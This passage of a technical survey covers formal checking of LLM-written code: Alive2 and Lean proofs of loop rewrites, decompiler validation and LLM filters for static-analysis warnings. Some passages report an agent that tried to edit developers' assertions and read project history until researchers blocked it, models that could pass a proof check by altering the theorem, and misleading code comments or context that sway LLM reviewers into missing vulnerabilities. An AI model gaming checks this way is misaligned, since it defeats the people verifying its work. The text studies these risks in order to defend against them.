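| Passed the tests, but Alive2 could not decide | 31 |

Of the 125 versions that passed the tests, at least 37 (30%) were therefore wrong. One original loop reads array c only when an item of b is zero or negative, while GPT-4's version always reads eight items of c. The extra reads can trigger undefined behaviour that the original avoids, but may have no visible effect in a test run. Taneja and colleagues report speedups of 1.1 to 9.4 times for the 57 proved versions, although some simple loops ran slower than the compilers' code.

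The proofs rest on three assumptions. The first is that different arrays do not overlap in memory. Suppose a loop sets a[i] to b[i] + 1, every cell contains 0, and b starts one cell before a, so that b[1] is the same cell as a[0]. The original loop writes the numbers 1 to 8, because each pass after the first reads the value the previous one wrote. The vectorised loop reads eight zeros before it writes anything, so it writes eight ones.

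The second assumption is that the number of passes is a multiple of the number of items handled at once. For n = 10, a vectorised loop written for multiples of eight would write to cells 0 to 15 and overrun the array by six cells. A compiler could use such a loop safely by adding code that tests both assumptions when the program runs and falls back on the original loop if either fails, much like the guarded call in the compiler section.

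The third concerns the number of passes. Like ESBMC, Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a fixed limit, and Taneja and colleagues set the limit for the vectorised loop at one pass. One of their loops multiplies the items of b by 2, 4, 6 and so on. The vectorised version starts with eight multipliers (2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16) and adds 16 to each after every pass. If the model had written 18 instead of 16, the first eight results would be right and the rest wrong, and the bounded check would accept the code. A test on an array of 16 items would expose this mistake, so using both tests and the bounded check catches more errors than using either alone.

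Raising the limit catches more mistakes but gives the solver larger formulas, so more of its searches run out of time or memory. Even with one pass, Alive2 at first left 82 of the 125 versions undecided. Taneja and colleagues reduced this to 31, mainly by unrolling the original loop themselves and removing tests that their assumptions made unnecessary.

When Alive2 cannot decide whether a rewritten loop is correct, the original loop is always available, but using it gives up any speed the model may have gained. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) describes CoV, which inserts checks that run with the program in these cases. It batches the checks and runs them in parallel to limit the slowdown. CoV increased the share of loops vectorised by 13.9% over LLVM's highest standard setting and by 10.6% over GCC's.

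### Whole functions

To get proposals that pass often enough to be useful, Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-3B, to write code that Alive2 can prove. The model rewrites one function at a time, starting from LLVM's unoptimised code. In the first stage of training, its score was

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it also matches the output of LLVM's hand-written peephole pass exactly. The number b, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the answer's text is to that output. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore scores between 1 and 2, a proved answer at least 2, and an exact match 4. The similarity term gives the model some guidance even when all its answers are wrong. A later stage rewards only proved code that is faster than the input.

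| Result on 4,386 test functions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct, and different from the input | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Proved correct, but a copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Wrong | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid syntax | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The untrained model looked fairly reliable because it mostly returned the code unchanged. Training made it slightly more likely to give a wrong answer but over five times as likely to give a useful one.

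Fang and colleagues estimated that the trained model's code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's hand-written pass. They added up the typical delay of each instruction, without running the programs. The model beat the hand-written pass on about a fifth of the functions. A compiler that used the better of the two for each function would gain 17% over the pass alone.

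The low share of undecided cases probably reflects how Fang and colleagues chose the functions. They trained only on functions for which Alive2 could prove the hand-written pass correct, and they built the test set the same way. Ordinary programs are likely to contain more functions that Alive2 cannot decide. Some functions were excluded because the hand-written pass itself had made an invalid change, which Fang and colleagues say is quite common, so hand-written passes need checking too.

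### Proofs that Alive2 cannot complete

Alive2 can be slow even on short functions. For unsigned numbers, (x / y) × y ≤ x is true whenever y is not 0, because division rounds down. Liao and colleagues ran Alive2 on the 32-bit version, and it had not finished after two hours. Multiplication and division turn into large circuits over individual bits, which obscure the simple algebraic reason the inequality holds.

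Alive2 also checks one number size at a time, but compiler developers usually want a rule that works for every size. The rule that replaces `x + 1 > x` with `true` when overflow is undefined holds for 8, 32 and 64 bits but fails for 1 bit. A signed one-bit number can only be 0 or −1, so the 1 in the rule is read as −1. When x is 0, the comparison becomes −1 > 0, which is false. No overflow has occurred, so the replacement must also be false, but the rule makes it `true`.

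Liao and colleagues built a system called Trivet that replaces the solver with a language model and the proof assistant Lean. It works on two tasks in parallel:

- **Proof:** Conventional code writes the theorem to be proved and divides it into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur. It completes the routine cases automatically. The model, GPT-5.5, then has to prove that both versions return the same value in the remaining cases, and that the replacement adds no undefined behaviour.
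- **Refutation:** The model proposes specific inputs, and number sizes if the rule is general. Conventional code evaluates both versions on them and builds a proof that the rewrite is wrong.

Lean's kernel checks both kinds of proof, and its error messages guide the next attempt. Trivet also confirms that the model has not changed the theorem, left a gap in the proof or added an axiom, because a model could otherwise pass the kernel's check by proving something easier.

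| Rewrites | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fixed size, no loop | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Invalid, fixed size, no loop | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Valid, general size, no loop | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Invalid, general size, no loop | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | Only up to a fixed number of passes |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | Only up to a fixed number of passes |

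Liao and colleagues deliberately made half of the fixed-size cases hard for Alive2, so the comparison doesn't show how often Alive2 fails in ordinary use. Alive2 proved each of the 15 easy valid cases in under a second, while Trivet needed about eight minutes on average. Running Alive2 first and using Trivet only on the remaining cases would make sense.

For loops, Trivet replaces unrolling with an invariant that the model supplies. One example divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result:

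```
x = n / a
q = 0
while x >= b:
    x = x - b
    q = q + 1
return q
```

The proposed replacement returns n / (a × b) directly. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts from 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100 / 12 also rounds down to 8. The invariant is

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first term counts the subtractions already made and the second counts those still to come. Each pass moves one from the second term to the first, so the equation holds after any number of passes. When the loop ends, x is less than b, the second term is 0, and q is the right answer. The proof also uses the original's assumption that a × b is not zero and does not overflow.

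So far, Trivet handles only integer instructions and single-block loops that the rewrite removes entirely, so it could not check LLM-Vectorizer's output, which reads and writes memory and still contains a loop. Its guarantee also depends on a formal model of LLVM's intermediate code, which Liao and colleagues had to extend for these experiments.

EquiVM, the Lean framework for Ethereum contracts from the first section, applies refinement to entire programs, with a readable specification in place of the original code. For any call from any starting state, a contract's bytecode must match an execution of the specification unless it runs out of gas, the fee that pays for computation. If the bytecode succeeds, the specification must allow a success with the same final accounts and returned data. If the bytecode cancels the call and undoes its changes, the specification must allow that too.

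Any property proved about the specification therefore also holds for the bytecode. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved, from a short token contract's specification alone, that the recorded total supply always equals the sum of all balances, then transferred the result to the deployed code. The specification can't make a false theorem about the bytecode provable, but if it is too permissive, little follows from the proof.

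Agents also drafted the specifications, which took one to five hours per contract, and ran them against the bytecode to find mistakes before starting the proofs. This work exposed a known compiler bug in two cases. Of the nine proofs recorded in detail, the agents completed four from the initial instructions alone, and the others needed a few human inputs. When developers changed one contract's source, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours; the original proof had taken 18.

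### From machine code back to C

Translation validation can also check a decompiler, which turns machine code into a language such as C. Compilation discards names, most types and much of a program's structure, so a decompiler has to guess them.

*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a decompiler for the assembly code that CompCert produces for AArch64, a common family of processors. It reverses nine of the compiler's steps. For the simpler steps, Priya and colleagues proved the reverse translation correct once and for all. For the others, untrusted analyses propose a higher-level version, and a validator with a machine-checked proof accepts or rejects it. These analyses contain no neural networks, but a learned model could replace them without weakening the guarantee.

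The validator checks the first step back from assembly by running CompCert's forward translation on the proposed code, and accepts the proposal only if the result is exactly the original assembly. Another step has to recover how much memory a function reserves for its data. The compiler rounds this number up, so several original values may fit, and DeCompCert tries them from the largest down until the validator accepts one. DeCompCert reuses CompCert's existing validator for register allocation.

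The hardest information to recover is each function's signature, meaning the number and types of its arguments and the type of its result. The assembly shows which registers a function uses but not whether a value is a number or an address. Priya and colleagues tested DeCompCert on assembly from about 2.16 million lines of C, divided into test cases that they call contexts.

| Source of signatures | Contexts accepted |
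|---|---|
| DeCompCert's own inference | 59.2% |
| Also declarations for the target platform | 70.1% |
| Also suggestions from the decompiler IDA | 76.1% |
| Full portfolio, with improvements and longer searches | 82.4% |
| Exact signatures supplied | 100% |

If every search fails, DeCompCert produces no certified C. IDA's suggestions aren't guaranteed to be correct, but adding them is safe because the same validators check the result. In the last row, where the signatures were right, the validators rejected nothing, so the remaining failures come from guessing the signatures.

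Under the theorem, the assembly matches every defined behaviour of the recovered C program. The guarantee has the same direction as in compilation, so the C may be less defined than the assembly. If the C divides by zero on some input, for instance, the theorem does not constrain what the assembly does from that point. Proving that the C program has no undefined behaviour establishes that the two are observably equivalent.

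The guarantee starts from a typed form of the assembly, which a trusted front end builds from the text. This form includes the guessed signatures, and an accepted signature may differ from the original. On 14 applications, DeCompCert's first guess matched the original signature 40.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Ghidra, a widely used decompiler. The method also applies only to CompCert's output. For arbitrary machine code, an analyst would first have to recover the instructions and jump targets.

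### Neural decompilers and tests

Neural decompilers handle a much wider range of programs and produce code that is easier to read, with plausible names and familiar structure, but that code can still be wrong. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a function that splits a number into two factors as close together as possible. LLM4Decompile, an existing neural decompiler, left out the test that the two numbers multiply to give the input.

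| Input | Original | Neural decompiler's version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 3 × 2 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 4 × 3 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 |
| 20 | 5 × 4 | 5 × 4 |
| 10 | 5 × 2 | 3 × 3 |

A test suite containing only the first four inputs would accept the wrong version.

Decaf generates many candidates for each function, compiles them, and discards those that fail to compile. A second model then estimates how likely each remaining candidate is to behave like the original machine code. With 32 candidates, at least one is right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a single attempt. On optimised functions from real projects, the version Decaf chose passed the tests 83.9% of the time, up from 26.0% for the best earlier neural decompiler.

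The second model improves the choice, but it is not a sound checker, because it can rank a wrong candidate highest. In a real investigation, Decaf returns its top-ranked candidate without proof, and the analyst cannot tell whether it is wrong. The evidence is stronger when the recompiled code is byte-for-byte identical to the original, as it was for 70.9% of these functions.

*PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests each recovered function inside the original program. It compiles the function, redirects the program's calls to it, and runs the program's own test suite. The rest of the program supplies realistic data, so nobody has to write tests for individual functions. If a test fails, the tool looks for memory errors, then pauses both versions at matching points and compares their values. A language model uses the differences to repair the code.

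In tests on two collections of standard command-line tools, 99.55% and 99.89% of the recovered functions behaved consistently. The figure stayed above 96% for programs stripped of names. These results are very good for code that someone will read or test further, but they cover only the paths that the test suites ran.

Tests can easily miss rare errors. Replacing `x + 1 > x` with `true` for 32-bit signed integers that wrap on overflow gives a wrong answer only when `x` is the largest integer, which is one of about 4.3 billion inputs. A million random tests would miss this error more than 99.9% of the time. A good tester would try the largest integer, but an attacker who studies the code may find an unusual input that the tester did not consider.

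The same limit applies to optimised code. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model whose assembly code passed the tests for 96.0% of programs and ran 1.47 times as fast, on average, as the output of GCC's highest standard optimisation setting. Discarding the 4% that failed would not guarantee that the rest were correct. In LLM-Vectorizer's experiment, Alive2 refuted loops that had passed their tests.

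*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) checks the output of neural decompilers by symbolic reasoning, which covers all inputs at once. It compares the neural version with a conventional decompiler's output, which is harder to read but more likely to be right. The tool works out what each version returns, what it writes to memory and which functions it calls, then uses an SMT solver to prove that these match. It pairs up the loops of the two versions and compares one pass of each, so it needs no limit on the number of passes. On a realistic set of functions, 90.1% of the checks took less than a second.

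The tool returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". It may return the second verdict even when the neural version is correct, because it sometimes cannot match correct code whose structure differs. When it returns that verdict, the analyst can fall back on the conventional decompiler's version.

An "equivalent" result from Faultless is also weaker than a result from DeCompCert's validators. Conventional decompilers make known kinds of mistakes, such as treating a 32-bit variable as a 64-bit one or returning a leftover value from a function that should return nothing. A strict comparison would reject a neural version that corrected such a mistake, so Dramko and colleagues allow for some of these differences. Faultless can therefore help an analyst decide whether to trust a readable version, but it does not prove that the version matches the machine code. If the neural version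 repeats an error from the conventional decompiler's output, the two will match even though both are wrong.

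## Filtering bug warnings when the model sets up the analysis

Static analysers raise so many false alarms that researchers have started using language models to remove the warnings that look false before anyone reads them. If the model wrongly removes a warning, it hides a bug that the analyser had found. The developer never sees the warning and so has nothing to check, whereas an analyst who doubts a readable version of a function can still consult the conventional decompiler's output.

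A single execution can confirm a warning. If an input makes the program write outside an array, the bug is real, however the input was found. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) relies on this. A language model marks suspicious lines, and KLEE, a tool that searches for inputs leading down particular paths, generates concrete inputs. The program then runs on those inputs with memory-error detectors built in. A wrongly marked line can lead KLEE to search uselessly, but it cannot cause a memory error in a program that has none.

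Dismissing a warning means claiming that no input, in any state the program can reach, triggers the error. One failed attempt to trigger it proves almost nothing, and neither does a plausible explanation of why it can't occur. A filter can always safely keep a warning, since this only takes someone the time to read it. It is harder to find a checker that accepts a dismissal only when the error really cannot occur.

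### Letting the model decide

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes BugLens, a filter with no such checker. It filters taint analysers' warnings about Linux kernel drivers. A language model first judges whether harm could follow if an attacker fully controlled the suspicious value, ignoring every check in the code. If it could, the model looks for the conditions that limit the value and judges whether they are strict enough. Prompts guide the model through each step, and BugLens takes the majority of several answers.

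Suture, one of the taint analysers, produced 251 warnings, of which 24 were real bugs. With the model o3-mini, BugLens removed 218 of the 227 false alarms and none of the real bugs. It also kept four real bugs that human reviewers had dismissed.

That result depended heavily on the model and the prompts. On 120 warnings that included 22 real bugs, the five other models tested dismissed between 1 and 13 of the real bugs. When Li, Pei and colleagues simply asked o3-mini whether each warning was real, it dismissed 18 of the 22. Even with the full prompts, some individual answers from o3-mini dismissed real bugs, and only the majority vote corrected them.

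### A guard that looks sufficient

One bug that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked comes from an audio driver for Android phones. In simplified form:

```
1  v = control.value[0]             # 64-bit number chosen by the user
2  if v > 16: return error
3  n = v converted to 32 bits
4  i = 1
5  while i < n:
6      items[i] = control.value[i]  # items has 16 cells, 0 to 15
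7      i = i + 1
```

The loop can run past cell 15 because the test on line 2 does not always keep n at 16 or below. The test has no lower limit, and v has twice as many bits as n. The conversion on line 3 keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which can turn a negative number into a positive one. For example, −(2³² − 17), or −4,294,967,279, passes the test because it is less than 16, but its lowest 32 bits represent 17.

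| Value of v | Passes line 2? | Value of n | Last cell written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 17 | No | – | None |
| −1 | Yes | −1 | None |
| −4,294,967,279 | Yes | 17 | 16, outside the array |

A sound analyser that tracks ranges would catch this. After line 2, its range for v runs from the lowest 64-bit integer to 16, so after the conversion n could be any 32-bit integer, and the analyser warns about line 6.

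### A small program around the suspect code

Running such an analyser on a whole kernel is impractical, because it would have to work through a huge amount of startup code and shared state. Analysing the suspect function alone is fast, but it loses facts that the rest of the kernel establishes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, have a language model supply the missing context. Their system, EVIDENT, works as follows:

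1. Conventional code extracts four things from the original warning: the untrusted input, the operation that may fail, the points the value passes through on the way, and the chain of function calls that leads there.
2. The model picks a function in that chain as the starting point. It then writes a harness, a small C program that creates the objects this function expects, connects them and calls it. The model can look up definitions in the kernel's source.
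3. Wherever a number enters, the model has to use a special operation that stands for every value of that number's type. The model chooses where the input goes but not its range.
4. Three checks test the harness. If one fails, the model gets the error and tries again.
5. Eva, the sound analyser that LOUPE tuned, analyses the harness together with the real driver code. EVIDENT removes the warning only if Eva rules out the reported error.

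EVIDENT keeps the warning in every other case, including a timeout or a harness that the model cannot repair. Starting late in the chain of calls skips any tests that earlier functions would have applied to the input. Eva therefore analyzes inputs that the real program would have rejected, which can preserve a false alarm but cannot hide a bug.

### A sound verdict on the wrong program

Suppose the model could choose the range of v. The driver's ordinary users send values from 0 to 16, so the model might sensibly write that range into the harness. Eva would then determine that n is at most 16 and that the loop never goes past cell 15. It would correctly report no error for the harness, but the driver would still have the bug, because an attacker can send a negative number.

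Let P be the original program and H the harness. Eva can prove that no execution of H reaches the error. To draw the same conclusion about P, we also need to know that:

if any execution of P reaches the error, some execution of H reaches it too.

EVIDENT does not prove this, because doing so would require the precise analysis of P that was impractical in the first place. A tool that checks a guessed loop invariant can test it against the original loop, and Kishor and colleagues' checker must prove that every data flow missing from a summary is impossible. In EVIDENT, by contrast, the analyser examines a program that the model itself proposed. An unproved assumption, such as a range of 0 to 16, is no safer when it is written as code.

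The three checks look for mistakes that Li and colleagues had seen models make:

| Check | A mistake it caught | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | The harness gave an index its full range, then returned early if the index was too large | Each numeric input still has its full range when the driver code starts |
| Sink reachability | An object had the wrong layout, so the analysis stopped at an invalid read before the suspect operation | Eva actually reaches the suspect operation |
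| Path reachability | A missing callback made the driver take a fallback route to the same operation | No reported point is unreachable while a later one is reachable |

The second check matters because Eva raises no alarms about code it never reaches. Without the check, the absence of alarms would look like a proof of safety.

A harness can pass all three checks and still hide a bug. For example, a driver might check that `a.length` is at most 16, store a number from the user in `b.length`, and then copy `a.length` items into a 16-cell array. If a and b can be the same object, the copy can overflow. A harness that creates two separate objects gives every number its full range and reaches every reported point, but it rules out the overflow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that errors their checks don't catch could still filter out real bugs. They also assume that the model is trying to do the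 task, not to get round the checks.

Besides the harness and Eva, EVIDENT's trusted base includes its hand-written models of some kernel functions and the step that matches Eva's alarms to the original warning. An overly restrictive function model could hide a bug in the same way as a bad harness. The matching could go wrong because the two analysers represent the program differently and may report different line numbers for the same code.

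### Results on 200 warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. For comparison, they ran BugLens with the same four language models. They also ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source before making its decision. A second version of Codex had instructions to be especially careful not to dismiss real bugs. They ran each method three times and took the majority result.

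| Model | Filter | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs removed, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to be careful | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
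| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |

BugLens did much worse here than in its original test. The new test used different models. It also counted a warning as real whenever the reported error could occur, harmful or not, so Li and colleagues switched off the step in which BugLens judges harm.

With GPT-5.5, the filters that let the model decide were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than EVIDENT, but accuracy treats a hidden bug and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that hiding a bug is as bad as leaving c false alarms for someone to read. EVIDENT leaves 58 false alarms and hides no bugs, so its penalty is 58. BugLens leaves 33 false alarms and hides 14 bugs, so its penalty is 33 + 14c, and the penalty for the careful version of Codex is 37 + 11c. EVIDENT is the best of the four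 if c is more than about 1.9, and c is surely much higher for security bugs in a kernel.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT still left 98 of the 200 warnings to read, and 58 of those were false alarms. Li and colleagues examined the false alarms and found that some had several causes. In 22 cases, the driver's code did prevent the error, but Eva was not precise enough to prove it. In 21, the simplified models of other functions left out limits that the real functions impose. In nine, the harness left out a caller's check. Each attempt cost about $0.50, and each warning took about ten minutes, mostly to run Eva.

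With weaker models, EVIDENT was less useful but removed no warnings about real bugs. GPT-5.4 mini left 47 warnings unresolved, compared with one for GPT-5.5. In six cases across the three weaker models, a warning about a real bug was unresolved because the harness failed a check and the model could not repair it. EVIDENT kept the warning in all six cases.

The filter removed none of the 40 bugs, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the 40 were a random sample of all such bugs, a filter that wrongly removed 7% of them would still have about a one in twenty chance of removing none. All four models were tested on the same bugs, so the results do not count as 160 independent tests. The sample was not random either, since 39 of the 40 bugs came from Suture and from just two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues had also developed the checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although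 with a fifth model. On other software, models may make mistakes that the checks do not cover.

### Which restrictions mattered

Li and colleagues also measured what happens when the model has more freedom, using GPT-5.5 throughout:

| Version | False alarms removed | Real bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses input ranges; no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs have their full range; no checks | 99 | 1 |
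| Full EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| Full EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |

Eight of the nine bugs in the first row disappeared because the model chose too narrow a range, as in the example of 0 to 16. The narrow ranges also removed more false alarms, so a developer who looked only at the number of false alarms removed would think this version was the best.

Full ranges accounted for most of the improvement, and the checks kept only one more bug from being missed. The checks had the same effect when Li and colleagues applied them to the harnesses from the second row, so the improvement was not due to luck in generating new harnesses. But for GPT-5.5, the evidence that the checks prevent missed bugs rests on a single case.

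In the last row, the model received Eva's results and could overrule them. This removed four fewer false alarms and hid four real bugs. For three of those bugs, the model reasoned wrongly about C's integer rules, which also make the audio driver's bug easy to miss. For the fourth, it dismissed an alarm from Eva because it judged the operation safe.

### Testing the stand-ins

A stronger check is possible for the stand-ins in a harness. When a harness leaves out a function that the suspect code calls, it needs a stand-in that describes what the function might return. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) lets an agent write these stand-ins but tests each one against the real function. The verifier CBMC, which like ESBMC searches for errors within a limited number of loop passes, looks for any argument that makes the real function return something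 the stand-in excludes.

In their example, a function takes a 16-bit number, makes it positive and limits it to 10. It fails for −32,768 because 32,768 does not fit in 16 bits, so the number stays negative and the function returns −10. The calling code assumes the result is never negative. The agent started with a stand-in that could return anything and narrowed it step by step. The last row below is an added example of a stand-in that is too narrow.

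| The stand-in may return | Includes every real result? | What CBMC finds in the calling code |
|---|---|---|
| Any 16-bit number | Yes | A false alarm: −67 for input 0 |
| −10 to 10 | Yes | A false alarm: −4 for input 0 |
| 0 to 10, or −10 | Yes | A false alarm: −10 for input 0 |
| 0 to 10, or −10 if the input is −32,768 | Yes | The real bug |
| 0 to 10 | No, it leaves out −10 | Nothing, so the bug would stay hidden |

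To distinguish real bugs from false alarms, the tool runs the real code on the values that CBMC found. If the code fails in the same way, the agent reports a bug. Otherwise it narrows the stand-in and tests it again. In trials on the networking tool curl and the library libuv, the agent's harnesses exposed all three historical bugs that Shanmuganathan and colleagues had chosen, and running the real code prevented 11 false reports. In the fixed code, CBMC proved one of the three functions safe and gave no conclusive result for the other two.

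Narrowing stand-ins in this way might help EVIDENT with the 21 false alarms left by its loose function models. But narrowing requires the omitted function's source code, and it does not test how the harness prepares its inputs. The agent's instructions tell it to keep inputs small enough for CBMC's loop limit, and neither of the tool's guards checks whether this leaves out inputs that matter. A harness may also cause false alarms by starting from a state that the full program never reaches, since the resulting failure in the real function may not be possible in the real program. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), which has agents write specifications and stand-ins for a similar verifier, likewise treats a clean result as valid only under those assumptions and up to a loop limit.

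The agent also tried to edit the developers' assertions and to read the project's history, where it might have found the fix, and Shanmuganathan and colleagues had to block both. EVIDENT's assumption that the model is trying to do the task may therefore not always hold.

People write misleading harnesses too. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,005 harnesses, mostly human-written, from 24 open-source projects. It found that 63% restrict the inputs, which is often legitimate, and that 35 harnesses contain errors in what they specify or assume. One harness was meant to exclude only two addresses, A and B, but it excluded any address that was "not A or not B", which is true of every address. The proof passed because there was nothing left to check. Shanmuganathan and colleagues' tool requires at least one execution to reach the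 end of the harness, so it would reject such a proof.

### Reordering warnings instead of removing them

A model can also help by ranking the warnings, with those most likely to be real at the top, without removing any. *Combining Formal and Informal Information in Bayesian Program Analysis via Soft Evidences* (Li and Zhang, 2025) does this with a framework called NESA, which is unrelated to the NESA in the data-flow section. The framework attaches a probability to each rule of a conventional analysis, which gives every warning a probability too. A neural network then adjusts these probabilities using information that ordinary analysers don't use, such as variable names.

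One example is a Java program with classes for animals. The analysis warns about two places where the program treats an animal as a particular species. One is a real error, in which a dog reaches code written for dolphins. The other is a false alarm, which arises because the analysis ignores the order of statements and so infers that `dog1` may hold a dolphin. Both warnings start with a probability of 0.9.

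The network estimates from the names alone how likely two variables are to refer to the same object. A score of s multiplies the odds by s / (1 − s). For `animal` and `dog`, which matter to the real error, the score is 0.91, so the odds rise about tenfold. For `dolphin` and `dog1`, which matter to the false alarm, it is 0.79, so the odds rise less than fourfold. The real error gets a probability of 0.98 and the false alarm 0.95, so the real error is listed first. Both warnings stay on the list however wrong the network is.

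In a test on eight Android apps, the average position of the true warnings improved by 44.7%. In one app with 110 warnings, the only true one moved from 33rd place to first. In a test on eight Java programs, the average improvement was 44.9%. The warnings in that test were claims about which objects a variable may refer to, and Li and Zhang counted a claim as true if a more precise analysis confirmed it.

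The harm from ranking a true warning low depends on how far down the list people read. One of the Java programs, moldyn, had 2,400 warnings, of which 640 were true. A perfect list would put the true ones in the first 640 places, so their average and median positions would both be 320.5. NESA's list had the same median, so its first 321 warnings were all true. But the average was 450.5, so the other 319 true warnings were on average about 260 places lower than in a perfect list. Li and Zhang found that a few true warnings stayed far down because the network had wrongly predicted the facts behind them.

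If each warning took five minutes to read, the full list would take 200 hours. A developer with 40 hours would read only the first 480 warnings, so the ranking would in effect filter out the rest. A low rank is still better than removal, because the warning stays on record and someone can return to it, for example after a crash in the same code. Ranking also suits the warnings that remain after a filter such as EVIDENT.

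Bingo, an earlier system, also changes the order of the warnings as people read them. It asks the user whether the top warning is real and recalculates the probabilities after each answer. On the smaller Java programs, it found about as many true warnings as NESA in the first 200. But the repeated recalculation is slow, and on four of the eight programs Bingo could not process 200 answers in a week of computing. Bingo's information comes from people who have inspected the warnings, so it could correct some of the network's mistakes if the two systems were combined.

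### Text that sways a model's verdict

Names and comments are useful clues, but they do not affect what a program does. A false comment cannot change Eva's analysis of a piece of code, but it may mislead a model that judges the code directly.

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether comments in code can mislead models into missing vulnerabilities. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs, each containing one known vulnerability, and only the comments varied. Misleading comments, such as claims that someone had already approved the code, changed the detection rate by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Removing all comments made the weaker models worse because it also removed useful information. Giving the models a conventional analyser's findings helped most, recovering 47% of the vulnerabilities they had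 missed.

This is only partly reassuring, because Thornton wrote the programs himself and fixed the comments in advance. An attacker could adapt the comments to the code, a threat that *ALIBI* (2026) investigates.

Information around the code can have a larger effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and varied its stated author, the description of the task, and the supposed findings of an earlier review. All eight models they tested changed some of their verdicts. The average effect was 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier review and 18.4% for the author. The alarming versions made the models more likely to call any code vulnerable, often without identifying the actual flaw, but no better at finding vulnerabilities. In a simulated review system, when the surrounding information was falsely reassuring, a model missed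 up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected.

The two studies together suggest caution about passing one tool's findings to a model as hints. True findings helped Thornton's reviewers, but Shahriar and colleagues show that a false "safe" verdict can lead a model to overlook a vulnerability.

EVIDENT limits this risk because Eva makes the final decision. But the model reads the kernel's source, including its comments, when it builds the harness. Li and colleagues did not test it on misleading text. If a comment falsely stated that a value is always between 0 and 16, the input range check would reject a harness that used that range. But the checks might accept a harness that relied on a false comment to decide which objects to connect.

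## When the checker or the specification is wrong

EVIDENT relies on Eva for its final verdict, and the systems that prove loop invariants or code rewrites rely on a solver or the proof assistant Lean. A fault in one of these checkers could cause it to accept a false answer. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks its proofs, had such a fault in July 2026.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

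Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar wrote with help from AI and published on 25 July. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing had found no exception.

According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof on 28 July to a short proof of False, which no consistent system can prove. Every other statement follows from False, so the same method could have been used to "prove" anything. The Lean team posted a fix an hour after his report and released a corrected version that day.

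The fault concerned data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. The kernel replaces such a definition with a simpler one and checks that. It never checked parts of the original that were missing from the simpler version, so those parts could contain a malformed expression. Ordinary source code could not trigger the fault, because Lean checks the same expressions when it reads the source. An exploit had to run a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura stresses that the error was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic, but the argument for an untrusted proposer requires both to be correct.

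The proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did inspect the hidden expression, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the expression through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

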